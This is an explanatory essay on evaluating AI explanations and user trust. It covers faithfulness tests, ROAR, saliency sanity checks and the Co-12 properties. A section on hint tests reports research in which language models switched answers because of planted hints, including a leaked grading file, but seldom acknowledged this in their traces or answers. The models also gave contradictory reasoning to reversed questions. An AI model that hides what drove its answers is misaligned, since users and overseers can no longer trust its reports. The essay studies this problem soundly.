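# Evaluating the quality of AI explanations and their effect on user trust

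## What AI explanations are and what it means to trust them

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the study of how to give people reasons for what AI systems do. In this field, an explanation gives a person information about why a system produced a particular output, such as a diagnosis or a credit score. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could already list the rules that had led to a diagnosis, which was fairly easy because people had written those rules by hand. Machine learning instead adjusts a model's internal settings to fit past data. A large model may have billions of these settings, and nobody can read the reasons for an output directly from them.

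People can read simple models directly. A short decision tree, for instance, is a handful of yes-or-no questions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. More complicated models need an explainer, which is a method or second model that produces the explanation. Explanations produced after the output, for a model that people cannot read directly, are called "post-hoc".

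Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the demand for explanations to what they call incompleteness in how a problem is specified. A bank, for example, may want a fair model for approving loans but be unable to write down everything it means by "fair". The bank can check how often the model is right, but no test can cover the whole requirement. An explanation gives someone a chance to notice what the specification left out.

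### One refusal, explained five ways

Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 a year asks a bank for a loan. The bank's AI estimates his chance of default at 32 per cent, against an average of 12 per cent for all applicants, and recommends refusal. The loan officer can accept the recommendation or override it.

The people and most of the figures here are invented, but the lending arrangement is real. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a study of small business lending, describes a lender where people alone made the decisions from 2016 to 2020 and an AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have seen the AI's recommendation when deciding, and they may approve a loan that the AI would reject.

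Our officer might see a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. Her bar chart shows that low income adds 11 percentage points to the risk, two missed payments add 8, a short time in the job adds 4, and owning a home takes off 3. LIME and SHAP are the dominant methods for producing such scores. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many altered copies of the case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for cases close to this applicant's. SHAP, developed by Lundberg and Lee, starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and scores each input by the change it makes, averaged over every possible order. Unlike LIME scores, SHAP scores always add up to the difference between the average output and the output for this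 case, which here is the 20 points between 12 and 32.

A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the model's output, without describing how the model works inside. Our applicant's case matches the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). His income was £30,000, and he would have got the loan if it had been £45,000. Usually many such statements are true of one case. Wachter and colleagues look for small changes, but they add that the smallest is not always the most helpful, because some things about a person can't change. They had the officer less in mind than the applicant, who may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or know what to do before applying again.

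The officer could also see the five earlier borrowers whose files most resemble this one, four of whom defaulted. Bankers reason from past cases too, so the format is easy to understand. But someone had to decide what "resemble" means, and the model may not have made any such comparison.

Another kind of explanation is the written post-hoc rationale, a sentence or two of prose that a text generator produces after the decision. It might read: "The applicant's income is modest for a loan of this size, and recent missed payments suggest strain on his finances."

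If the bank's AI is a language model, it may also write a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that comes before the answer. The trace could show that existing debts take £900 of a monthly income of £2,500, or 36 per cent, which is above the bank's guideline of 30 per cent, so refusal looks right. Unlike a rationale, a trace is written before the recommendation and can therefore influence it, though nothing guarantees that it does.

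### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose the officer reads one of these explanations and refuses the loan. In everyday speech, saying that she trusts the AI could describe either her opinion of it or what she did. Researchers have found that they need to distinguish the two.

Most studies define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition borrowed from a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this attitude from reliance, the behaviour of following the system's advice. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by observing what people do.

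Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not of the user. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) defines it relative to a "contract", which states something the AI is supposed to do. An AI is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. The bank's model could be trustworthy as a predictor of default and untrustworthy as an impartial judge of applicants from different neighbourhoods, so a question about whether the officer trusts the model has to specify what she trusts it to do. On this account, trust also requires something to be at stake. The officer trusts the score only if she sees that it could be wrong, and that a wrong score could leave the bank with a bad debt.

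Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two. Suppose a bank's AI is poor at predicting loan defaults. One loan officer likes its polished screens and trusts it, but a committee is making all the decisions this month, so she never relies on its advice. A colleague thinks the same AI is useless, but he accepts whatever it recommends because he has forty files to clear by five o'clock and must write a memo for every override. He relies on the AI without trusting it. The bank then installs an excellent model without announcing the change. A third officer, who remembers a default that the old model failed to predict, continues to ignore the AI. The new model is trustworthy, but this officer neither trusts it nor relies on it.

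Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this "reliance without trust". In experiments, too, people's behaviour can differ from their attitudes. Scharowski and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

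Jacovi and Miller would call the trust of the officer who likes the screens unwarranted. In their terms, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model better or worse would change how much a user trusts it. The officer would keep trusting the model however much it declined, as long as the screens stayed the same.

Confusing these terms has made the evidence harder to interpret. Scharowski and colleagues compare two experiments that both set out to measure trust. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and explanations raised "trust", measured as the percentage of cases in which people went along with the machine. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions, and the explanation interface did not change "trust", measured as a score on a survey scale. Because the experiments measured different things, their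 results may not contradict each other.

The bank should want appropriate reliance, not simply more trust or more reliance. This means that the officer follows the AI when it is right and rejects its advice when it is wrong. Over-reliance is when she follows the AI's recommendation to refuse a man who would have repaid, and under-reliance is when she overrides a correct recommendation to refuse and the man defaults. Researchers have several competing formulas for scoring appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis point out that a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will perform well without ever telling good advice from bad. In real lending, scoring is also difficult because the bank seldom learns whether a person it refused would have repaid.

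### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can misreport how a model reached its recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process behind the model's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have one without the other. Many papers use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness.

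Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is faithful but looks absurd. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. When they applied LIME to one of its predictions, the words LIME identified as important included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. The classifier really had learned to use these words. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The explanation is unconvincing as a reason for the prediction, but it was very useful because it showed that the classifier would not be as accurate on messages from other sources.

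In the reverse case, our bank's model might refuse an applicant mainly because of their postcode. The text generator was trained on refusal letters written by human officers. Those letters mention income and missed payments, so its rationale does too, and the officer who reads it finds nothing to object to. Jacovi and Goldberg single out generators trained on human-written explanations as a design where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are legal, such as when a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached reasons for the model's own.

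Under US credit rules, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", according to the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator. The postcode letter would fail that standard however well it read.

Language models make the problem harder because they are trained to produce fluent, sensible-sounding text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their explanations of their own answers are plausible by default, and that most evaluations have also looked at plausibility. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) raises the same doubt about reasoning traces, asking whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision process. It warns against confusing this with another common use of "faithful", for an answer that sticks to the text the user supplied. A trace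 can quote every figure in the loan file correctly and still misreport why the model recommended refusal.

Nobody can observe that internal process directly, so researchers test faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), the results can vary by task and model, and how to validate them is still an open problem.

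### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers can run several kinds of study to test whether the officer's explanations are any good. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort these studies by how close they come to real use, and most later work has kept their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation, which is the closest to real use and the most expensive, tests explanations with real users doing their real task. For example, a study of whether explanations help doctors diagnose would have doctors make diagnoses with them. Explanations written by human colleagues are a natural baseline. In lending, ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

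Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks. Experimenters can ask lay participants which of two explanations is better, have them predict the model's output from the input and the explanation (a test of simulatability), or ask what would have to change for the output to change. For example, in *Credit where credit is due*, a study from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 adults five hypothetical credit applications, each with an algorithm's decision and one of four styles of explanation. Participants earned money for correctly accepting or challenging the decision. An overview of the data available to the algorithm worked best on average. It helped people catch flaws in the decision logic, but made them worse at noticing that the algorithm had used incorrect data. People who saw more of the algorithm's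 inner workings felt more confident in their judgement but judged worse on average, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people how they feel.

Some experiments fall between these two levels. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants played loan officers, but the $10,000 loans were real ones from a private US lender. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants sought out the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations.

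Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a program to compute a stand-in for quality, such as how few inputs the explanation mentions, without testing the explanation on people. This is cheap and repeatable but only as good as the stand-in, so Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly after experiments with people have shown that the stand-in matters. Researchers have not followed that order very closely. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) cites a literature survey in which 58 per cent of the research used quantitative evaluation, 33 per cent relied on anecdotal evidence, and 22 per cent ran a user study.

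### Five views and where they part

People who agree on these terms still disagree about what to aim for. Some want explanations to be faithful, so that the officer reads what actually drove the model's recommendation, however odd it looks. Others want her to understand the explanation well enough to predict what the AI would recommend for the next applicant. Others take a more practical view and call explanations good if she follows more of the right recommendations and fewer of the wrong ones. A broader view is that her trust depends on a chain that runs from the data through the model and the explainer to the people who supply them and to the officer herself. Proponents of this view draw the chain as a "dependency model". Still others would base her trust on tests of how often the AI gets cases like this one right, whether or not anyone can explain its answers.

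These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a computed score or user ratings can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The second is whether explanations help people accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, or mainly make people more willing to agree. The third is how trust changes when the source of the advice is biased, or when the explanation is biased and hides what the model did.

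## The view that a good explanation is faithful to the model

The loan officer reads an explanation to learn why the AI recommended refusal, so an explanation that gives some other reason has failed. People who hold this view judge an explanation first by its accuracy about the model. They also want it to be readable and useful, but they think readability does harm when the content is wrong, because it makes the error harder to notice.

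For the model that refuses applicants because of their postcode, a faithful bar chart would put postcode at the top, and the officer could then override the recommendation and report the problem. The fluent rationale about income and missed payments gives her no reason to do either, and may well leave her more confident in the refusal than if she had read no explanation.

People cannot always tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by examining it carefully. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) studied methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. It compared the highlighted pictures with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no access to the classifier. Some of the pictures looked strikingly similar. The outline of a bird seems a sensible reason for the answer "bird", so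 a viewer who expects a sensible reason will accept it even if the classifier relied on something else.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* that when an explanation looks wrong, the fault may lie in the explainer or in the model, and you can't tell which by inspecting the explanation. When LIME highlighted "Posting" as a sign of atheism, the explanation looked odd because the classifier did rely on that word. A panel rating explanations for reasonableness would have marked it down even though it was faithful to the model.

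Ratings might still be an easy substitute if plausible explanations usually turned out to be faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) provides a little evidence that they do. It compared several language models and found that those with more plausible explanations also tended to have more faithful ones. But the plausibility scores came from another language model, GPT-4o, and according to the paper, the small sample is a reason for caution. A tendency across models is also very weak evidence about the one explanation on the officer's screen.

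### Deleting what the explanation cites

Most automatic tests of faithfulness work by deletion. If the model relied on the inputs that an explanation cites, then taking them away should change the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that read text, measure this with two scores. In both, *p* is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction:

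comprehensiveness = *p*(whole input) − *p*(input without the cited parts)

sufficiency = *p*(whole input) − *p*(cited parts alone)

Suppose the bank's AI gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90, and the explanation cites the missed payments and the short time in the job. A tester deletes those two facts from the file and runs the model again. The probability falls to 0.40, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. She then restores the two facts, deletes everything else, and gets a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both scores are good, because the probability falls sharply without the cited facts and barely changes when only those facts remain. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a *low* score means that the cited facts are sufficient.

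An explanation that cited the entire file would get a perfect sufficiency score, so the tester has to limit how much an explanation may cite. For explainers that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words in turn and average the results. They also run the test on randomly chosen words to check whether the explainer's choices are better than random.

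The benchmark contains seven sets of texts in which people marked the passages that support the right answer, so DeYoung and colleagues could compare an explainer's faithfulness with its agreement with human readers. One explainer they tested was attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. Attention matched the human markings better than LIME on five of the seven sets, but LIME was more faithful on all seven, as measured by both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On a set of commonsense questions, attention scored 0.606 for agreement with people and 0.080 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.544 and 0.223.

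A serious objection to this is that a loan file with half its fields blank is unlike anything the model was trained on, and models can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. The probability may fall because the file is unfamiliar rather than because the deleted facts mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68 per cent of ordinary test pictures, but on only 0.5 per cent after they blanked out 90 per cent of the pixels at random. A new model trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information was still there, so the first model's accuracy fell mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures, rather than because the missing pixels were vital.

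Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". An explainer ranks the pixels of every picture by importance. The experimenters replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour in both the training and test pictures. They then train a model from scratch on the altered pictures and measure its accuracy, repeating this five times to even out chance. The better the explainer is at finding the informative pixels, the more accuracy should fall.

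To test the method, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless inputs and started removing the informative ones.

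Hooker and colleagues found that three popular methods did no better than random choice on three large collections of real pictures, and often did worse. The methods were plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and two refinements called integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which add random noise to a picture several times and combine the resulting maps, did far better.

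One problem with ROAR is that it tests a newly trained model instead of the one being explained, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If two parts of a picture carry the same information, the original model may have used only one of them. When that part is removed, the new model can learn from the other, so an accurate explanation would get a poor score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so blur may explain some of the difference in scores.

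A developer can also manipulate deletion scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did so by adding a procedure that detects when words have been removed from an input. On one of the ERASER datasets, the comprehensiveness score for attention rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's performance on the task did not change. Even the score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Deletion scores depend on how a model handles inputs with words deleted, which ordinary users never submit, so a vendor could improve the scores without making any explanation more accurate. This makes them safer to use as a private check than as a published target.

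### Scrambling the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different test, which damages the model and leaves the input unchanged. If an explanation reflects what the model learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation.

In the first version, the experimenters replace the model's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the layer nearest the output. After each step they produce the explanation again and compare it with the original. In the second version, they shuffle the labels on the training pictures, so a shoe may be labelled "coat", and train a new model until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compare its explanations with those for a model trained on the correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues argue that an explanation that stayed the same after someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random would not explain anything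 about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, a method that highlights broad regions of a picture, passed the test. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid called Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps hardly changed as the experimenters scrambled the network, so the maps could not have reflected what it had learned.

After the experimenters had randomised several blocks of the network, the integrated gradients map still looked much the same, and a viewer could make out the bird. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, had become unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomisation began, so the map no longer carried the same information.

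Passing does not establish that an explanation is faithful. Nauta and colleagues describe sensitivity to the model as necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can change when the model changes and be wrong both times. Failing may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the pictures. When each picture contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object and passed. One possible reason is that an ordinary photograph often contains a single prominent object, so maps for very different models look alike.

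The tests disagree, so a developer who reports a single favourable score has given little evidence that an explanation is faithful. Plain gradients pass the scrambling test but do no better than chance under ROAR, and guided backpropagation fails one version of the scrambling test and passes another.

### Twelve properties, and how many get tested

Nauta and colleagues conclude that explanation quality has several parts, which evaluators should measure separately. They collected the properties earlier writers had asked for and reduced them to twelve, which they call the Co-12.

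| Property | Question it asks | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the explanation match what the model did? | Content |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | Content |
| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Content |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Content |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why this output and not another? | Content |
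| Covariate complexity | Can people understand the features it refers to? | Content |
| Compactness | How short is it? | Presentation |
| Composition | How clear are its format and organisation? | Presentation |
| Confidence | Does it include accurate information about certainty? | Presentation |
| Context | Does it suit this user's needs and expertise? | User |
| Coherence | Does it fit what people already know and believe? | User |
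| Controllability | Can the user correct it or interact with it? | User |

Correctness is another name for faithfulness, and coherence is another name for plausibility. Some of the properties on the list conflict. A complete account of a large model would be far too long to be compact, and an accurate account of a badly trained model won't be coherent. Someone who puts faithfulness first would settle such conflicts in favour of correctness, but the list doesn't require that.

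Nauta and colleagues examined what researchers measure in 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method at twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked right. Only a minority ran user studies, and fewer than a quarter of those studies recruited experts in the relevant field, or about one paper in twenty overall.

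Even the papers with quantitative tests mostly measured only one or two of the twelve properties, and 73 measured exactly one, often coherence. Across the whole set, researchers tested coherence and agreement with the model's outputs most often, so they checked whether explanations looked right more often than whether they were correct. Practice may have improved since 2020. *EXCODER* (2026), a method for classifying data recorded over time, uses the Co-12 to choose its tests and covers five of the properties, including correctness.

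### When explainers disagree and nobody has the answer

Suppose the officer's bank runs both LIME and SHAP on the same refusal. LIME ranks the missed payments as the most important factor, and SHAP ranks income first. If a good explanation must match the model, at least one of these seems to be bad, and the officer can't tell which.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Among the practitioners interviewed for the paper, 84 per cent said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. None of the practitioners seemed to have a principled way to resolve them.

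Part of the disagreement is less troubling than it looks, because explainers can measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves for applicants close to this one, and SHAP divides up the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output, so both could be accurate. But the officer sees two bar charts with the same labels, and unless someone explains the difference, she will think they conflict.

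*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explainers agree more about it. The developer can then choose how much disagreement to tolerate. This may spare the officer some confusion, but explainers that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong. The Co-12 scheme classifies agreement between methods as coherence rather than correctness, which seems right.

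Researchers have no list of the model's real reasons to check an explanation against. Hooker and colleagues point out that if researchers already knew which inputs mattered to the model, they would not need an explainer. Critics can therefore fairly ask what a faithfulness score measures.

The best reply is that researchers can build models whose workings they know. Nauta and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a white-box check, the tester runs the explainer on a model simple enough to read. The bank could write a scorecard that subtracts 40 points for each missed payment and ignores postcode, then see whether LIME recovers those rules. In a synthetic-data check, the tester invents the data. She might generate thousands of applicants whose defaults depend only on the ratio of debt to income, train a model on them, and see whether the explainer identifies that ratio. Nauta and colleagues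 stress that she must first confirm that the model learned the intended rule, for instance by showing that its accuracy is almost perfect.

These checks are good at exposing failures. If an explainer can't recover the rules of a scorecard, there is no reason to trust it on anything larger. Success is harder to interpret, because a method may work on a scorecard with five rules and fail on a model with billions of settings. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since critics can nearly always find a case where a method fails. They think researchers should instead ask how faithful a method is, and how often, on the kind of model and input where people will use it.

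### Planting a hint for a language model

A reasoning trace has no importance scores to check, but an experimenter can still know one of the model's reasons by supplying it herself. She can then look for it in the trace.

*CRoS* (2026) sets out a careful version of the test. The experimenters start with questions that the model answers correctly, then ask each one again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. A second language model then judges whether the trace mentions the hint's influence. The faithfulness score is the share of switches for which it does. If a model switches on 50 questions and its traces mention the hint's influence on 20 of them, the score is 40 per cent. Questions where the hint made no difference don't count, since there is no influence to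 report.

The idea goes back to 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, or worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), these features changed the models' answers across a range of reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration for modern language models.

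Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to produce long traces by default, and many people hoped these traces would be more faithful. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models with six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a leaked copy of the grading code. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. A long trace is not a sign of faithfulness, because the unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones.

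Young repeated the test in early 2026 on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. In their traces, models acknowledged a user's suggested answer in 53.9 per cent of cases, but a pull towards consistency with an earlier answer in only 35.5 per cent.

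It also matters which text a person reads, because many products hide or summarise the trace and users mainly see the shorter answer that follows it. In Young's keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces referred to the hint, against 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that this gap depends heavily on the model, with rates of divergence ranging from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A more mundane explanation is that answers are short and people expect them to contain only the solution. Either way, a loan officer who saw only the answer would often not learn what had influenced it.

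The difference between the 2025 and 2026 figures does not show that traces have become much more faithful, because the figures depend on how faithfulness is measured. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) scores the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases classes 74.4 per cent of the traces as faithful. The figure rises to 82.6 per cent when a panel of three language models also judges the cases that the search missed, and it is 69.7 per cent with a single, stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The scoring method also changes how models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel and seventh under the single judge.

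Most of the difference comes from what each method counts as an acknowledgement. A trace might mention that the user favours option A but argue for A only on other grounds. The phrase search counts that as faithful, while the stricter judge requires the trace to treat the hint as a reason for the answer. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, the panel method gives 97.3 per cent and the strict judge 53.9. The stricter standard seems closer to what faithfulness means, since a passing mention doesn't show a reader why the model gave its answer. Young does not claim that any of the three methods is correct, and recommends that researchers publish a range.

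Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test. A trace has to leave things out because it compresses a vast computation into a few paragraphs, so they argue that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They found that other tests often rated the flagged traces as faithful, in more than half of cases for some models. Giving models more computation raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can affect the answer through the trace, by changing the reasoning that the model writes down and then follows.

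This is a good objection, which in Co-12 terms is that the hint test confuses correctness with completeness. But the omissions still matter to the officer, because the hint test is designed to count only those that changed the answer. If a trace discusses income and debts accurately but leaves out the postcode that changed the decision, every sentence in it may be true and she will still misunderstand why the bank is refusing this man. Zaman and Srivastava do establish that an omission alone can't show that the rest of the trace is unfaithful.

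Other tests examine the rest of the trace. In some, experimenters cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't using those steps. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues tried this on Claude models and found that the answer depended on the trace much more in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A trace for a hard calculation may therefore deserve more trust than one for an easy question.

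*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a way to test the reason given in a trace. Suppose the decisive reason given for recommending refusal is that debts take 36 per cent of the applicant's income, above the guideline of 30. The tester lowers the debts to 24 per cent of income, changes nothing else, and runs the model again. If it still recommends refusal, the stated reason wasn't decisive. The bank could run this test on its own files without planting anything.

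Unfaithfulness also appears when no one has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who asked leading models pairs of questions such as whether X is greater than Y and whether Y is greater than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave reasoning to support each answer. At least one of those arguments must have justified an answer that the model reached some other way.

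Developers can train models to do better on any of these tests, but improvement on one may not carry over to another, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The thesis compares tests that alter the text of a trace with tests that make the model "unlearn" the knowledge behind a step, and finds that the two are related but not interchangeable.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude from this literature that developers should present a trace as an explanation of the model only if they have tested its faithfulness by some further method, and that they should publish the result alongside the claim. Barez and colleagues would still keep the traces, because a trace can help people follow an answer and alert a monitor to bad behaviour even when it is an incomplete record of how the model got there.

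## The view that a good explanation is one people understand

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) defend the view that an explanation is good if it helps the person it is meant for understand the AI better. They show that a faithful explanation can still be useless to people, using the example of a printout of all a model's internal settings. The printout would be perfectly faithful, but a loan officer would learn nothing from reading it.

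Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) say in *Metrics for Explainable AI* that whether a statement is an explanation depends on what the reader already knows and is trying to do, and is not a property of the statement itself. "His debts take 36 per cent of his income" may explain the refusal to the officer, who knows the bank's guideline, but mean very little to the applicant.

Accuracy still matters under this view, because an officer who comes away with a false belief about the AI has misunderstood it. But researchers who hold this view check for false beliefs by questioning the officer, instead of deleting inputs or scrambling the model.

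### What people want from an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller thought most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. This worried him because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

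His best-known conclusion is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. When the officer asks why the AI recommended refusing this man, she may be thinking of a woman with the same income whom it approved an hour earlier. The man's low income doesn't explain that difference, but his two missed payments might. If she is wondering why the AI wouldn't approve a smaller loan for the same man, the explanation needs to address the size of the loan.

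Contrasts can also make explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that an explainer has to find only the difference between two cases, not every cause of one of them. However, according to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks traditional theories can account for the ones that are. A designer can probably ignore this dispute, since contrasts may be useful even if they aren't essential.

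Miller also found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They expect a selection of causes, and they are good at picking one or two from a very large number. They usually explain things to each other in conversation, and adjust what they say to what they think the listener already believes. The officer could tell a colleague that the applicant has paid on time since March, and the colleague, unlike a bar chart, would take that into account.

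Finally, people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If the officer is told that "applicants like him default 32 per cent of the time", she will still want to know why. This is a problem for machine learning because today's successful models typically work from correlations, as Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) note in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*. The AI's explanation that missed payments raised the risk score can be true, but the officer may take it to mean that missed payments cause defaults.

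Miller's review is a good guide to what people will accept as an explanation, but weaker evidence about what will help them understand a model correctly. Miller himself notes that cognitive biases influence which causes people select. For example, the letter that gives income and missed payments as the reasons is short, selective and easy to follow, even though the real reason was the postcode.

### Asking people to rate explanations

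The simplest way to find out whether people understand an explanation is to ask them. Hoffman and colleagues wrote two questionnaires for this, with very similar content. Researchers who did not build the system fill in the goodness checklist, which has seven yes-or-no items. Users fill in the satisfaction scale after working with the system. They rate eight statements from 1 to 5, including one that says the explanation "has sufficient detail". Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the AI.

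Thirty-five people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers helped validate the satisfaction scale by saying which items were essential. One item that many found confusing was dropped. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items, was 0.86. Researchers usually want at least 0.7.

Eight volunteers then rated good explanations and deliberately bad ones, on subjects such as how cruise control works. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The higher average also exceeds the published eight-item scale's maximum of 40, so the volunteers presumably used a different version. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but this evidence for it seems weak.

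The System Causability Scale, by Holzinger and colleagues, focuses more on causes. They use "causability" to mean how far an explanation gives a user causal understanding effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly in a particular setting. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, including "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality", and the score is the total divided by 50. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the scale with one doctor's ratings of a tool that predicts heart disease, which gave a score of 0.86, but they had not yet validated the scale.

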